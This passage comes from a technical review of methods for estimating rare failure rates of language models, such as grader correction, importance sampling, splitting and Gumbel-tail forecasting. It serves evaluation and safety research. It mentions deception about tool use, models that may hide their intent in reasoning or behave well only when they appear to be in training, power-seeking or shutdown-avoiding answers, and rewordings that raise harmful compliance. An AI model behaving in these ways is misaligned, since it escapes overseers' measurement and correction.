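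The correction also fails when the grader flags nothing. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand. The automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. With p = 0, the formula gives zero or a negative number, whatever the true rate is.

The cause was mostly how the company had connected the parts. The gate used only crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks, not the scores from the model-based grader. In a later set of 220 conversations, that grader recorded a suspected bug in 125, and the gate still passed all of them. The conversations were artificial and deliberately included many difficult orders, so the defect counts are not estimates for real customers.

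### Two-stage audits

A two-stage audit measures the grader's mistakes on the same outputs whose failure rate the evaluator wants. The grader first sorts all outputs into flagged and unflagged. People then check the flagged outputs, or a random sample if there are too many, and also a random sample of the unflagged ones. Finally, the evaluator weights the failure share in each group by the group's size:

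θ = p × a + (1 − p) × b,

where a is the share of checked flagged outputs that are real failures and b is the same share for unflagged outputs.

In the running example, people check all 1,090 flagged outputs and confirm 90 failures. This removes the false alarms, so f no longer matters. The other 998,910 outputs contain the ten failures that the grader missed. If people check 5,000 of these at random, they will most likely find no failures, and the estimate is 90 failures per million. But by the rule of three, up to 3 in 5,000 of the unflagged outputs could still be failures, or about 600. If the sample does contain one of the missed failures, it counts as about 200 failures, and the estimate rises from 90 to 290 per million.

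Most of the checks are therefore on the unflagged outputs. Checking 30,000 of them without finding a failure would show that the million outputs contain between 90 and about 190 failures. This takes about 31,000 checks in total. The same number of checks on randomly chosen outputs would find about three failures, which gives a wider interval of 20 to 280 failures in the million.

### Prediction-powered inference

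Prediction-powered inference uses a hand-labelled random subset to estimate how much the grader overcounts failures on average. If a subset of 100,000 outputs contains 10 failures and the grader flags 109, the overcount is 99 per 100,000. The evaluator subtracts this from the flagged rate in the much larger set that only the grader has labelled. The method doesn't require separate estimates of the grader's sensitivity and false-positive rate, and it works for numerical scores as well as yes-or-no labels.

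A refinement called PPI++ starts from the failure rate in the hand-labelled subset and uses the grader only to adjust it:

θ = (hand-labelled failure rate) + λ × (flagged rate in the large set − flagged rate in the subset).

With λ = 0 the grader has no influence, and with λ = 1 this is ordinary prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the best λ and proves that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction. For rare failures, the best λ is close to the share of flags that are right, about 8% in the running example.

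The table applies their variance formulas to 100,000 randomly chosen outputs labeled by hand and 10 million more labeled only by the grader. The true failure rate is 10 per 100,000, and the grader's sensitivity is 90%.

| Method | Standard error if f is 1 in 1,000 | Standard error if f is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand labels only | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 11.2 | 1.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10.1 | 1.4 |
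| PPI++ | 3.0 | 1.4 |

(Standard errors are in failures per 100,000.)

The grader's false-positive rate matters much more than the choice of correction method. With the less accurate grader, two of the three methods do worse than using the hand labels alone, and PPI++ gains almost nothing from 10 million machine-graded outputs. With the more accurate grader, PPI++ is as precise as hand labeling five times as many outputs.

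Graders can have low false-positive rates for some kinds of failure. In Williams and colleagues' OpenAI study, the grader for extremist content flagged only 0.8 of every 100,000 GPT-5.2 replies in real use. Even if every flag was wrong, its false-positive rate on that traffic was about 1 in 100,000. The low flag rate doesn't show how many failures the grader missed.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and both grader error rates together, using hand labels to restrict the error rates to plausible ranges. This adds a little bias but reduces random variation. The squared error was up to about 9% lower than with comparable methods (about 5% in typical error). When the outputs were also split by the grader's confidence, it was up to about 30% lower than with the strongest alternative (about 16% in typical error).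 The gains were largest when hand labels were scarce.

### Errors in the labels themselves

All these methods treat the hand labels as correct. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently check 80 conversations from their ordering agent for defects. One flagged 15 and the other 9, with 8 in common. Seven of the eight conversations they disagreed on contained a real defect that one of them had missed. They agreed on 90% of the conversations, but that figure overstates how reliably they caught defects, because most conversations had none.

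Reviewers also flag good outputs by mistake, which limits how low a failure rate they can measure. If they wrongly fail 1 good output in 10,000, a perfect model will appear to fail at that rate, however many outputs they check.

Wrong answers in a benchmark's answer key also inflate measured failure rates and can hide improvements. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on five of them. A model that answers every question correctly will still have a measured failure rate of 0.5%. If one model's true failure rate is 0.1% and another's is 0.05%, their measured rates will be about 0.6% and 0.55%, so halving the true rate looks like an 8% improvement. METR has a similar concern that a few broken tasks could distort a 99% time horizon. Rates as low as the 0.0254% that Kim and colleagues reported are meaningful only if the answer key is wrong less often than that.

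Grading mistakes are easier to find when models are strong, because people need to recheck only the few questions the models appear to get wrong. But this removes only the mistakes that count against a model. If the answer key is wrong and the model gives the same wrong answer, nobody rechecks the question.

### Why a grader's error rates change in deployment

A false-positive rate is an average over good outputs, some of which are much easier to grade than others. Suppose 1% of good outputs are borderline, and the grader wrongly flags 9% of those but only 1 in 10,000 of the rest. Its overall false-positive rate is about 1 in 1,000. If borderline outputs rise to 2% in deployment, the rate nearly doubles, even though the grader hasn't changed. An evaluator who still subtracts the old rate will report about 11 failures per 10,000 outputs when the true number is 1.

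Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction remains unbiased under a shift that makes failures more or less common, as long as the grader's error rates on failures and on good outputs stay the same. Prediction-powered inference becomes biased in that case, because the grader's average overcount depends on how common failures are. An evaluator can therefore use a calibration set with extra failures for Rogan-Gladen, but not for the basic form of prediction-powered inference, which needs a random subset of the outputs under study.

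Neither method is reliable if the grader's error rates change. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* applies error rates measured on pairs involving AI reviews to pairs of human reviews, and calls the assumption that they carry over "plausible but untested". *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* recommends a validation set from the same period as the data, and warns against validating on whatever cases are convenient, since risky content may be harder to grade.

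A grader's error rates can also depend on which model it is grading, and this directly affects relative changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions with known answers, using Mistral Large as the grader. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with one shared set of error rates, Gemma appeared to be 33 points less accurate (95% interval 19 to 49 points less). The grader was much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones than Qwen's.

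Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points worse to 53 points better. PPI++ with separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead, by an estimated 15 points, but its interval of 6 to 24 points missed the true difference. Checking whether the error rates differ helps but is not enough. In mathematics, where the two models were nearly tied, Fiedler found no clear difference in how well their answers were graded, yet the shared correction still put Gemma behind by 3 to 16 points.

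These were common errors. When failures are rare, a much smaller discrepancy in the grader's error rate is enough to distort the estimate. If the grader wrongly flags 110 per 100,000 good outputs from a new model instead of 100, the flagged rate rises slightly more than it would if the true failure rate had doubled from 10 to 20 per 100,000.

Williams and colleagues report the raw flagged rates from their graders, which they describe as validated but possibly imperfect. They used the same graders for the forecasts and for the rates after release, which makes the two comparable. But any false positives common to both would also make them agree more closely than the true rates do.

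### Grading without the model's reasoning

Some failures are hard to recognise from the answer alone. For example, to judge whether a model concealed its uncertainty, it helps to read its reasoning trace, the text it generates while working towards an answer. Outside evaluators usually can't see these traces, so OpenAI tested the effect of hiding them from the grader. It used new replies to conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and measured the multiplicative error, the factor by which the failure rate predicted from these replies differed from the rate in real use.

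Williams and colleagues studied GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For misalignment categories such as deception about tool use, the mean error was a factor of 2.5 with the traces and 3.1 without them, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.115). Sheahan and Carroll's blog post adds two older models, o3 and GPT-5, and reports factors of 3.6 with the traces and 4.0 without. The increase in error without the traces varied across categories, and the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

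The results suggest that outside evaluators can still measure many of these behaviours, though with so few categories, a real loss might not reach statistical significance. The comparison also doesn't measure how many failures the grader misses, because the rates in real use came from OpenAI's own model-based graders rather than human review. Williams and colleagues add that detecting deceptive behaviour often depends on traces that reveal the model's intent. A grader that relies on these traces could become less sensitive if future models reason less legibly or learn to hide their intent.

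## Sampling more often where failures are likely

Random testing is inefficient when failures are rare. Finding three serious failures might mean running and grading 100,000 conversations. An evaluator who has some idea of where failures occur can test more efficiently by sampling those cases more often than they arise in use, then correcting the estimated failure rate for the oversampling. Importance sampling is the standard way to make this correction.

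Let P be the test distribution, and let f(x) be 1 if input x leads to a failure and 0 if it does not. The tail error rate μ (mu) is the average of f over P. For any other distribution Q that covers the failures,

μ = Σ P(x) f(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × f(x).

The second sum multiplies and divides each term by Q(x), which leaves the total unchanged but makes it an average over Q. The evaluator can therefore draw inputs from Q and weight each failure by w(x) = P(x)/Q(x) instead of counting it as 1. If Q produces an input 50 times as often as P does, a failure on that input counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as Q can produce every failing input that P can produce.

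### How the weights help and how they mislead

Suppose assistant B makes serious mistakes only in refunds that involve a currency conversion. These are 1% of conversations, and B fails in 0.3% of them, which gives the usual 3 failures per 100,000. A direct test of 100,000 conversations would find about three failures, so its standard error would be 58% of the estimate. If half of the 100,000 test conversations were such refunds, the evaluator would find about 150 failures. Each would have a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, so the estimate would stay the same, but its standard error would fall to 8%. A direct test would need five million conversations to be as precise.

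Now suppose that B fails in 0.2% of currency conversations and in 1 in 100,000 of the others. The overall rate is still about 3 per 100,000, but a third of the failures are in ordinary conversations. An evaluator who doesn't know this uses currency conversations for 99,000 of the 100,000 tests. These produce about 198 failures with a weight of 0.0101 each, which together add 2 per 100,000 to the estimated failure rate. The other 1,000 conversations have only a 1% chance of containing a failure, but a failure there would have a weight of 99 and raise the estimate to about 101 per 100,000.

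The average over many such tests is correct. But 99 tests in 100 give an estimate of about 2, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.7 to 2.3, and the other one gives about 100. Nothing in the 99 tests shows that their estimates miss a third of the failures. If the evaluator left out ordinary conversations altogether, every test would give about 2.

Evaluators often draw a fixed share λ of the test inputs from the original distribution P, a precaution called defensive sampling. This keeps every weight at or below 1/λ. With a share of 10%, no weight exceeds 10, and the method needs at most ten times as many trials as direct sampling, even if the evaluator guessed badly about where failures occur. However, if Q does not target a type of failure, the test is no more likely to find it than a direct test one-tenth the size.

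Reweighting also doesn't fix the grader's mistakes, so without a separate correction the evaluator only gets a more precise estimate of how often the grader flags outputs as failures.

### The cross-entropy method

The ideal Q produces only failures, in proportion to how often each occurs under P:

Q*(x) = P(x) f(x)/μ.

Every sample from Q* would have the weight μ, so a single trial would give the exact answer. But an evaluator can't construct Q* without knowing which inputs fail and how often. The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein developed in the 1990s, approaches Q* in rounds. The evaluator draws inputs from the current Q, keeps the ones that failed and gives each its weight P(x)/Q(x). The next Q is the distribution that makes these weighted failures most probable, chosen from a family simple enough to sample from. In 2021 Mansur Arief and colleagues used the method on safety-critical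 physical systems, a class that includes automated vehicles.

Kim and colleagues applied it to language models in their study of school arithmetic problems. Their Q chooses each name and number in a problem independently, so a full update would set each value's probability to its weighted share of the failures. To avoid overreacting to a few failures, they moved only a tenth of the way there in each of ten rounds. A number that starts with 10% of the samples but accounts for 82% of the failures in every round would get 17% of the samples after one round and about 57% after ten. If a round contains no failures, Q does not change, so the method needs some failures to get started.

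They measured the saving by dividing the number of trials direct sampling needs by the number their method needs to produce an interval of the same width. The table gives examples from two of the three models, with 10% defensive sampling. Each answer is the majority vote over several attempts.

| Model and problem template | 4 votes | 8 votes | 16 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, template 0 | 3.7 | 6.5 | 16 |
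| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, template 6 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 156 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, template 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The 156-fold saving is an outlier. The largest saving for either of the other models was 17-fold, and many savings were between two- and five-fold. The outlier arose because Gemini's failures on template 6 were concentrated. 81% of them occurred when an area was 35, and in one printed example the model got 35 × 43 wrong. With fewer votes, scattered errors made the failures less concentrated, and most of the saving disappeared. On template 4, where Gemini failed on 2.6% of problems and its failures were spread over many values, the method was no better than direct sampling.

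The savings on a new test may also be somewhat smaller. Kim and colleagues tried many sample sizes and reported the most efficient ones, keeping only settings in which the 99% intervals contained the true rate in about 99 of 100 repetitions. They could check this because they had already run the models on all the inputs, which an evaluator using the method to save trials would not have done.

The method estimates small failure rates precisely enough to compare them. On template 0, Qwen failed 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss-20b. Gemini's estimated rate, from a million trials, was 0.0328%, or 1.3 times that of gpt-oss-20b. The standard errors were around 3% of the estimates or less, so even the smaller gap, between Gemini and gpt-oss-20b, is too large to be sampling noise.

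### Rare outputs from a single prompt

Importance sampling also works when the input is fixed and the model's output is random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use it to estimate elicitation probabilities, the chance that a particular query produces a harmful response. To show why one response per query is not enough, they first sampled 10,000 responses from each of five small open models to each of 313 harmful requests in a standard benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each complied with 1.6% of the requests when they gave only their most predictable answer. Over 10,000 samples, Llama complied at least once with 74% of the requests and Qwen with 64%.

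To avoid taking 10,000 samples every time, Angell and colleagues sampled from an altered version of each model that gives harmful responses more often. Each response's weight is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Both probabilities are easy to compute because a language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word), and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole response.

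Because the weight is also a product, small differences between the models compound. If the altered model makes each of 200 tokens 3% more likely than the original does, the response's weight is about 0.003, and if the original makes each token 3% more likely, the weight is about 370. The altered model must therefore fail often while writing much like the original. Angell and colleagues blended the two models to keep them close, and used the cross-entropy method to choose the version whose estimates would vary least.

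With 1,000 weighted samples, most estimates agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. The method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 direct samples would have only a 5% chance of containing at least one harmful response. Overall, it needed an estimated 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts in responses to harmless questions, and it helped most where the behaviour was rarest.

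The comparison is weakest for the smallest probabilities. Ten thousand direct samples can't measure a probability far below 1 in 10,000, and Angell and colleagues left out the queries for which direct sampling found nothing. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion. Without an independent check, we can't tell whether such an estimate is right or is too low because the original model fails in a way that the altered model rarely does.

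They then had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests that didn't try to trick the model being tested. For one request, the estimated probability that Qwen2.5-7B would respond harmfully was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the riskiest rewording. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the estimate for the same request rose from about one in a million to 19%. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the effect somewhat, but direct sampling confirmed that the riskiest rewordings produced harmful responses after fewer attempts.

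An estimate for one wording can therefore be a poor guide to the risk of the request. If the other 24 rewordings in the Qwen example had all stayed at 0.02%, the one remaining rewording would still have raised the average over the 25 to 1.8%, which is 90 times the estimate for the original wording.

### Combining several biased samples

A single Q has to reach the rare cases without producing huge weights, which becomes harder as the target gets rarer. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrowed a solution from statistical physics. They used a series of distributions, each a little more biased than the last:

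p_λ(x) = e^(−λφ(x)) p(x)/Z(λ).

Here p(x) is the model's own probability of writing text x, φ(x) is a score such as reading difficulty, and λ (unrelated to the defensive share above) sets the strength of the bias. Z(λ), the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, is not known in advance. But neighbouring distributions overlap, so the samples can be used to estimate how their constants are related. All the samples can then be weighted and pooled.

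To draw from a biased distribution, p_λ, Dorman and colleagues repeatedly cut a text at a random point and had the model rewrite the rest. They used the Metropolis–Hastings rule to decide whether to keep each new version, so that the texts eventually followed p_λ.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* tested biased sampling on TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, with one fixed opening about a rhinoceros. Direct sampling produced about four million stories, and biased sampling reached much further into the tails with about the same amount of generated text. The paper's conference summary describes finding completions with an estimated frequency of one in a hundred trillion using eight million generations. The stories with the highest reading level were mostly nonsense, including one that repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times.

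Doubling the length of the runs changed some of the far-tail estimates by nearly 100%, so Dorman and colleagues trust them only to the right order of magnitude. The method also depends on a score that changes gradually, as reading difficulty does. Many serious failures are either present or absent, and for those, they say, an evaluator would need a substitute score that rises smoothly and correlates well with the failure.

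### Splitting

Splitting also uses a graded score, but it does not need weights. It writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. With severity thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = τ,

P(S ≥ τ) = P(S ≥ L₁) × P(S ≥ L₂ | S ≥ L₁) × … × P(S ≥ τ | S ≥ L_(K−1)).

A probability of 1 in 100,000 is the product of five probabilities of 1 in 10. To estimate it, the evaluator draws 1,000 inputs and keeps the 100 with the highest severity scores. The lowest of those scores becomes the first threshold, L₁. The evaluator then makes small random changes to the 100 inputs, rejecting any change that lowers a score below L₁, until there are again 1,000 inputs. A Metropolis–Hastings rule keeps these distributed as they would be under P, given that their scores are at least L₁. The evaluator repeats the process until the threshold reaches τ.

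Five levels would take 4,600 trials, because each level after the first reuses 100 inputs. If the samples were independent, the standard error would be about 21% of the estimate, and direct sampling would need about 2.2 million trials for the same precision. In practice the reduction in trials is smaller, because inputs derived from the same parent are similar.

Splitting can miss a failure that has no milder versions. Suppose most of assistant B's mistakes cost $10 and come from rounding, while its $50,000 mistakes come from misreading an account number. Variations on the rounding mistakes will probably never lead to a misread account number, so the final levels will contain the wrong conversations or no failures. Importance sampling has the same problem when Q does not cover a failure type.

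Siu-Kui Au and James Beck published an engineering version called subset simulation in 2001, and Stefan Webb and colleagues applied splitting to image classifiers in 2019. Eshra and colleagues use subset simulation in RareTrap, their method for measuring runaway responses. It needs only the model's responses, so it works on commercial models whose internals are private. One of their tests estimated how often Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 would generate at least 20,000 tokens in response to artificial prompts. In the first 1,000 prompts, the top tenth of responses had at least 878 tokens. The next two thresholds were 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and in the last set 33.5% of responses reached 20,000. The estimate is therefore

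0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335,

or about 34 per 100,000, from 3,700 trials. The same number of direct trials would have produced about one such response.

RareTrap's headline claim of estimates from "as few as 200 evaluations" refers to much easier cases. In 16 of the 40 tests on open models, at least a tenth of the first 200 prompts produced the behaviour, so Eshra and colleagues stopped there and reported the direct count. In four other cases, they compared the full method with direct sampling, and its average over five runs was always within the interval from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in those comparisons.

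### Estimating without finding a failure

All the methods so far have to find actual failures. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared this approach with one that does not. Both were at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety. They tested three small transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) with one, two and four layers. As a harmless stand-in for failure, they used the model predicting a particular token after a random string of others. They drew these strings from eight input distributions, such as random English words or pieces of computer code.

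For each model and input distribution, Wu and Hilton ran the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to establish each token's true probability, then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method had to estimate these probabilities with about 65,500 runs of the model, too few for direct sampling to find most of the tokens even once.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. One chooses each input token independently, favouring tokens that raise the target token's score. The other changes one token at a time, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination. The alternative, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, records the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes before producing its output. Their main version splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part.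 This turns 65,500 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token.

Both importance sampling methods did better than activation extrapolation, which did better than direct sampling. Of the two, choosing tokens independently worked better on the smaller models, and changing one token at a time worked better on the larger ones. A simpler extrapolation, which fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the top score, was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

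This ranking depends partly on how one scores the estimates. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, Wu and Hilton's penalty is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high gets 1.4. An estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) objects that nobody would know the true probabilities in a real application. The adjustment also conceals that importance sampling often finds no example of the rarest tokens and returns exactly zero.

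Parulekar and Liu propose a penalty that stays finite at zero and lets the evaluator choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They also apply splitting to activations instead of text. When both kinds of error were penalized similarly, their splitting method was more accurate than Wu and Hilton's extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, extrapolation could do better because it tends to overestimate. Extrapolation treats uncorrelated parts as independent, which they may not be. The splitting method has a similar weakness, because it draws activations from a fitted distribution that may not match the real one in the tail.

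Wu and Hilton remain more interested in extrapolation despite its worse results. They give the example of a program that computes a cryptographic hash, which turns an input into a scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. Importance sampling would fail on a dangerous behaviour whose trigger is equally hard to find. Extrapolation might also offer a new way to reduce such behaviour, since developers could train a model to lower the behaviour's estimated probability. Doing this with importance sampling is essentially adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause failures and train on them.

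Distribution shift is a large part of why they want such estimates. Behaviour that is extremely rare in training may be common in deployment, either by accident or because someone is looking for inputs that cause it. The hardest case they consider is a model that behaves well only while it appears to be in training. They suggest testing it on a distribution wide enough to give some probability, however small, to any input the model might meet in deployment.

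A low enough failure rate on a wide distribution can guarantee a low failure rate in deployment. Suppose every possible input is at least one-millionth as likely under the wide distribution as in deployment. The failure rate in deployment is then at most a million times the rate on the wide distribution. To guarantee fewer than 1 failure in 100,000 in deployment, the evaluator would have to show a rate below 1 in 100 billion on the wide distribution, which is why ARC wants to estimate such small probabilities. Existing methods are far from able to do this for the failures that worry Wu and Hilton, which involve long responses or actions in the outside world. Their study covered single tokens and random strings.

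### Which distribution the rate belongs to

Each of these methods estimates the failure rate under a reference distribution that the evaluator chose. Kim and colleagues sampled names and numbers uniformly, Wu and Hilton used strings of unrelated tokens, and Dorman and colleagues used a single story opening. None of these inputs were sampled from what users send, and running more trials only makes the estimate more precise for the same reference distribution.

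RareTrap shows how much the choice can matter, though Eshra and colleagues warn against reading its results as deployment rates. When they replaced one small Qwen model with another as the source of the prompts' vocabulary, the estimated rate of repetitive responses fell from 5.0% to 0.09% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 5.7% to 0.6% for NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5-Lightning. The relative change between the two models, Qwen3.8-27B's rate divided by Nemotron's, therefore fell from 0.87 to 0.14. In each comparison, both models got the same prompts, so a common test set doesn't by itself ensure that a relative change will hold on other prompts.

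An evaluator can choose a more realistic reference distribution, but must then know how often each sampled input, or at least each group of inputs, occurs in deployment. In the second refund example, the weights assume that 1% of conversations involve a currency conversion. If the share in deployment is 3%, B's failure rate is about 7 per 100,000, but the estimate using the old weights will still be 3 per 100,000.

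## Forecasting failures rarer than the test can show

Suppose an evaluator has run 1,000 test queries without a failure and expects 100,000 queries in deployment. Counting gives an estimate of zero, and importance sampling has to find failures before it can estimate anything. Extrapolation measures how close each test query came to causing a failure, then uses the queries that came closest to forecast the worst query in a larger set. It needs far fewer trials, but it assumes how the tail continues beyond the data.

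### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-1,000-years flood from a century of river levels. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, resembles the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent values tend to follow a bell curve, almost regardless of the distribution the values came from. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the highest of many independent values tends towards one of three standard shapes.

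The shape depends on how the value grows as cases get rarer. In a heavy tail, such as that of insurance losses, each tenfold increase in rarity multiplies the value by a roughly constant factor, and the maximum follows a Fréchet distribution. In an exponential tail, each tenfold increase adds a constant amount, and the maximum follows a Gumbel distribution. The maximum of values from a bell curve also approaches a Gumbel distribution, but more slowly. If the values approach a fixed upper limit, each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, and the maximum typically follows a reverse Weibull distribution.

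If the tail is exponential, the evaluator can forecast by measuring how much the value rises between the 1-in-10 and 1-in-100 levels and adding the same amount for every further factor of ten in rarity. The evaluator can't use the theorem to determine which shape a particular dataset's tail has, or how far into the tail the approximation becomes accurate.

### The Gumbel-tail method

Jones and colleagues apply this reasoning to elicitation probabilities. Their Gumbel-tail method has four steps:

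1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each evaluation query.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ. The highest of m scores counts as the level that 1 query in m + 1 exceeds, the second highest as the level that 2 in m + 1 exceed, and so on.
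4. Extend the line to the rarity of interest. The forecast score for the riskiest query in n is −(log n + b)/a, and reversing step 2 turns it back into a probability.

The first logarithm in the score spreads out small probabilities, so that one in a million and one in a billion are far apart. The second removes the score's upper limit. A probability of 1 corresponds to an infinite score, so extending the line can never give a probability above 1.

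Jones and colleagues also offer a reason to expect a straight line. In language model training, the logarithm of the loss falls roughly linearly as the logarithm of computing power increases. Drawing more queries and keeping the riskiest one is also a kind of optimisation, with −log p as the loss, so it might follow a similar law. This is only an analogy, and the main evidence for the method is the accuracy of its forecasts.

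Suppose that 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least 5 × 10^-6, and that the fitted line has a slope of −5. Each tenfold increase in rarity then raises the score by (log 10)/5, or 0.46, which is the same as dividing −log p by 1.58.

| Rarity of the query | Score ψ | −log p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.50 | 12.2 | 5 × 10^-6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.04 | 7.7 | about 5 × 10^-4 |
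| 1 in 10,000 | −1.58 | 4.9 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.12 | 3.1 | 5% |

The riskiest of 100 queries would almost never produce the failure, even if the evaluator ran it thousands of times, but the riskiest of 100,000 would produce it about once in 20 attempts.

If the line in the example held throughout, the average elicitation probability, and therefore the tail error rate, would be about 4.4 per million. A deployment of 100,000 queries would then have a 36% chance of at least one failure. Slightly more than half of the failures would come from the riskiest 1 in 10,000 queries, and the least risky 99% would contribute less than 1%. Averaging the probabilities measured on 100 queries would therefore usually give a rate that is far too low.

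The forecast is sensitive to the slope, and ten points give only a rough estimate of it. Even for a perfectly straight tail, the standard error of a slope fitted this way is roughly 45%. Slopes of −3 and −7 are both within one standard error of −5, but the 1-in-100,000 probability would be 30% with the first and 1% with the second.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues ran their main test on requests for dangerous information about ten chemical and nine biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries meant to elicit the information. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

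These forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal distribution to all the evaluation queries instead of fitting a line to the top ten, was too low in 72% of cases. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

The average error was less impressive, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for the log-normal method. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 2,500 on average. The typical error fell from a factor of about 105 with 100 evaluation queries to about 22 with 1,000, while the log-normal method hardly improved.

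Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of queries whose probability of producing a harmful keyword would exceed a threshold between 10% and 90%, when such queries were too rare to expect even one in the evaluation set. The Gumbel-tail method was typically off by a factor of six or seven. The log-normal method was off by a factor of 2,000 or more, because moderately underestimating the risk of the rarest queries leads to enormously underestimating how many exceed a high threshold. For the chance of at least one failure across up to 500,000 queries, the Gumbel-tail method was typically off by a factor of about 20 and the log-normal method by about 330.

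In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues computed the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, or a keyword in it, instead of running each query many times. This takes less compute but misses every other wording of the same information, a limitation that Angell and colleagues point out in proposing their importance-sampling estimates as a replacement. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 responses to each of 10,000 queries. Their forecasts of the worst query were off by a factor of 1.5, compared with 3 for assuming that deployment would be no worse than the evaluation set. When the worst query crossed 50% only in deployment, three quarters of the forecasts were also above 50%.

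Jones and colleagues also tested less hostile inputs. They generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then forecast how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be, under the worst prompt, to choose a misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions, such as one that increased its power or avoided a shutdown. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, against 12 for the log-normal method. Where no evaluation prompt had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, the errors were 14 and 18 points respectively. The questions were synthetic, and a model's answers to them may not match what it would do in an open-ended task.

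The forecasts are too rough to support fine comparisons, such as a claim that one model fails half as often as another. In one application, Jones and colleagues used them to predict which of two models, one cheaper and one better, would write the most dangerous query on a fixed budget. The forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always giving the more common answer. When the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, it was right 79% of the time.

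Angell and colleagues also report a successful forecast, but it involved little extrapolation. They randomly divided their rewordings of harmful requests into an evaluation set (30%) and a deployment set (70%). If F is the share of evaluation queries with an elicitation probability no higher than some level, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds that level is 1 − F^n. This formula predicted the deployment results well, but the deployment set was only 2.3 times the size of the evaluation set, and nearly every request must have had rewordings in both.

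In all of Jones and colleagues' forecasting tests, evaluation and deployment inputs came from the same distribution. The "deployment" sets were also artificial and, in the main test, at most 900 times larger than the evaluation sets. Jones and colleagues say they studied a change in the number of queries, not the kind. They hope that past queries will often resemble future ones, but note that attackers adapt to a model and that users find new uses for it. They suggest, among other things, continually updating the forecast during deployment so that it reflects the inputs the model is currently receiving.

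### Where the errors come from

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analysed why these forecasts miss. For the highest score in deployment, they show that approximately

forecast − actual = T + C − G,

where T is noise, C comes from curvature in the tail, and G comes from rare types of input that are missing from the evaluation set.

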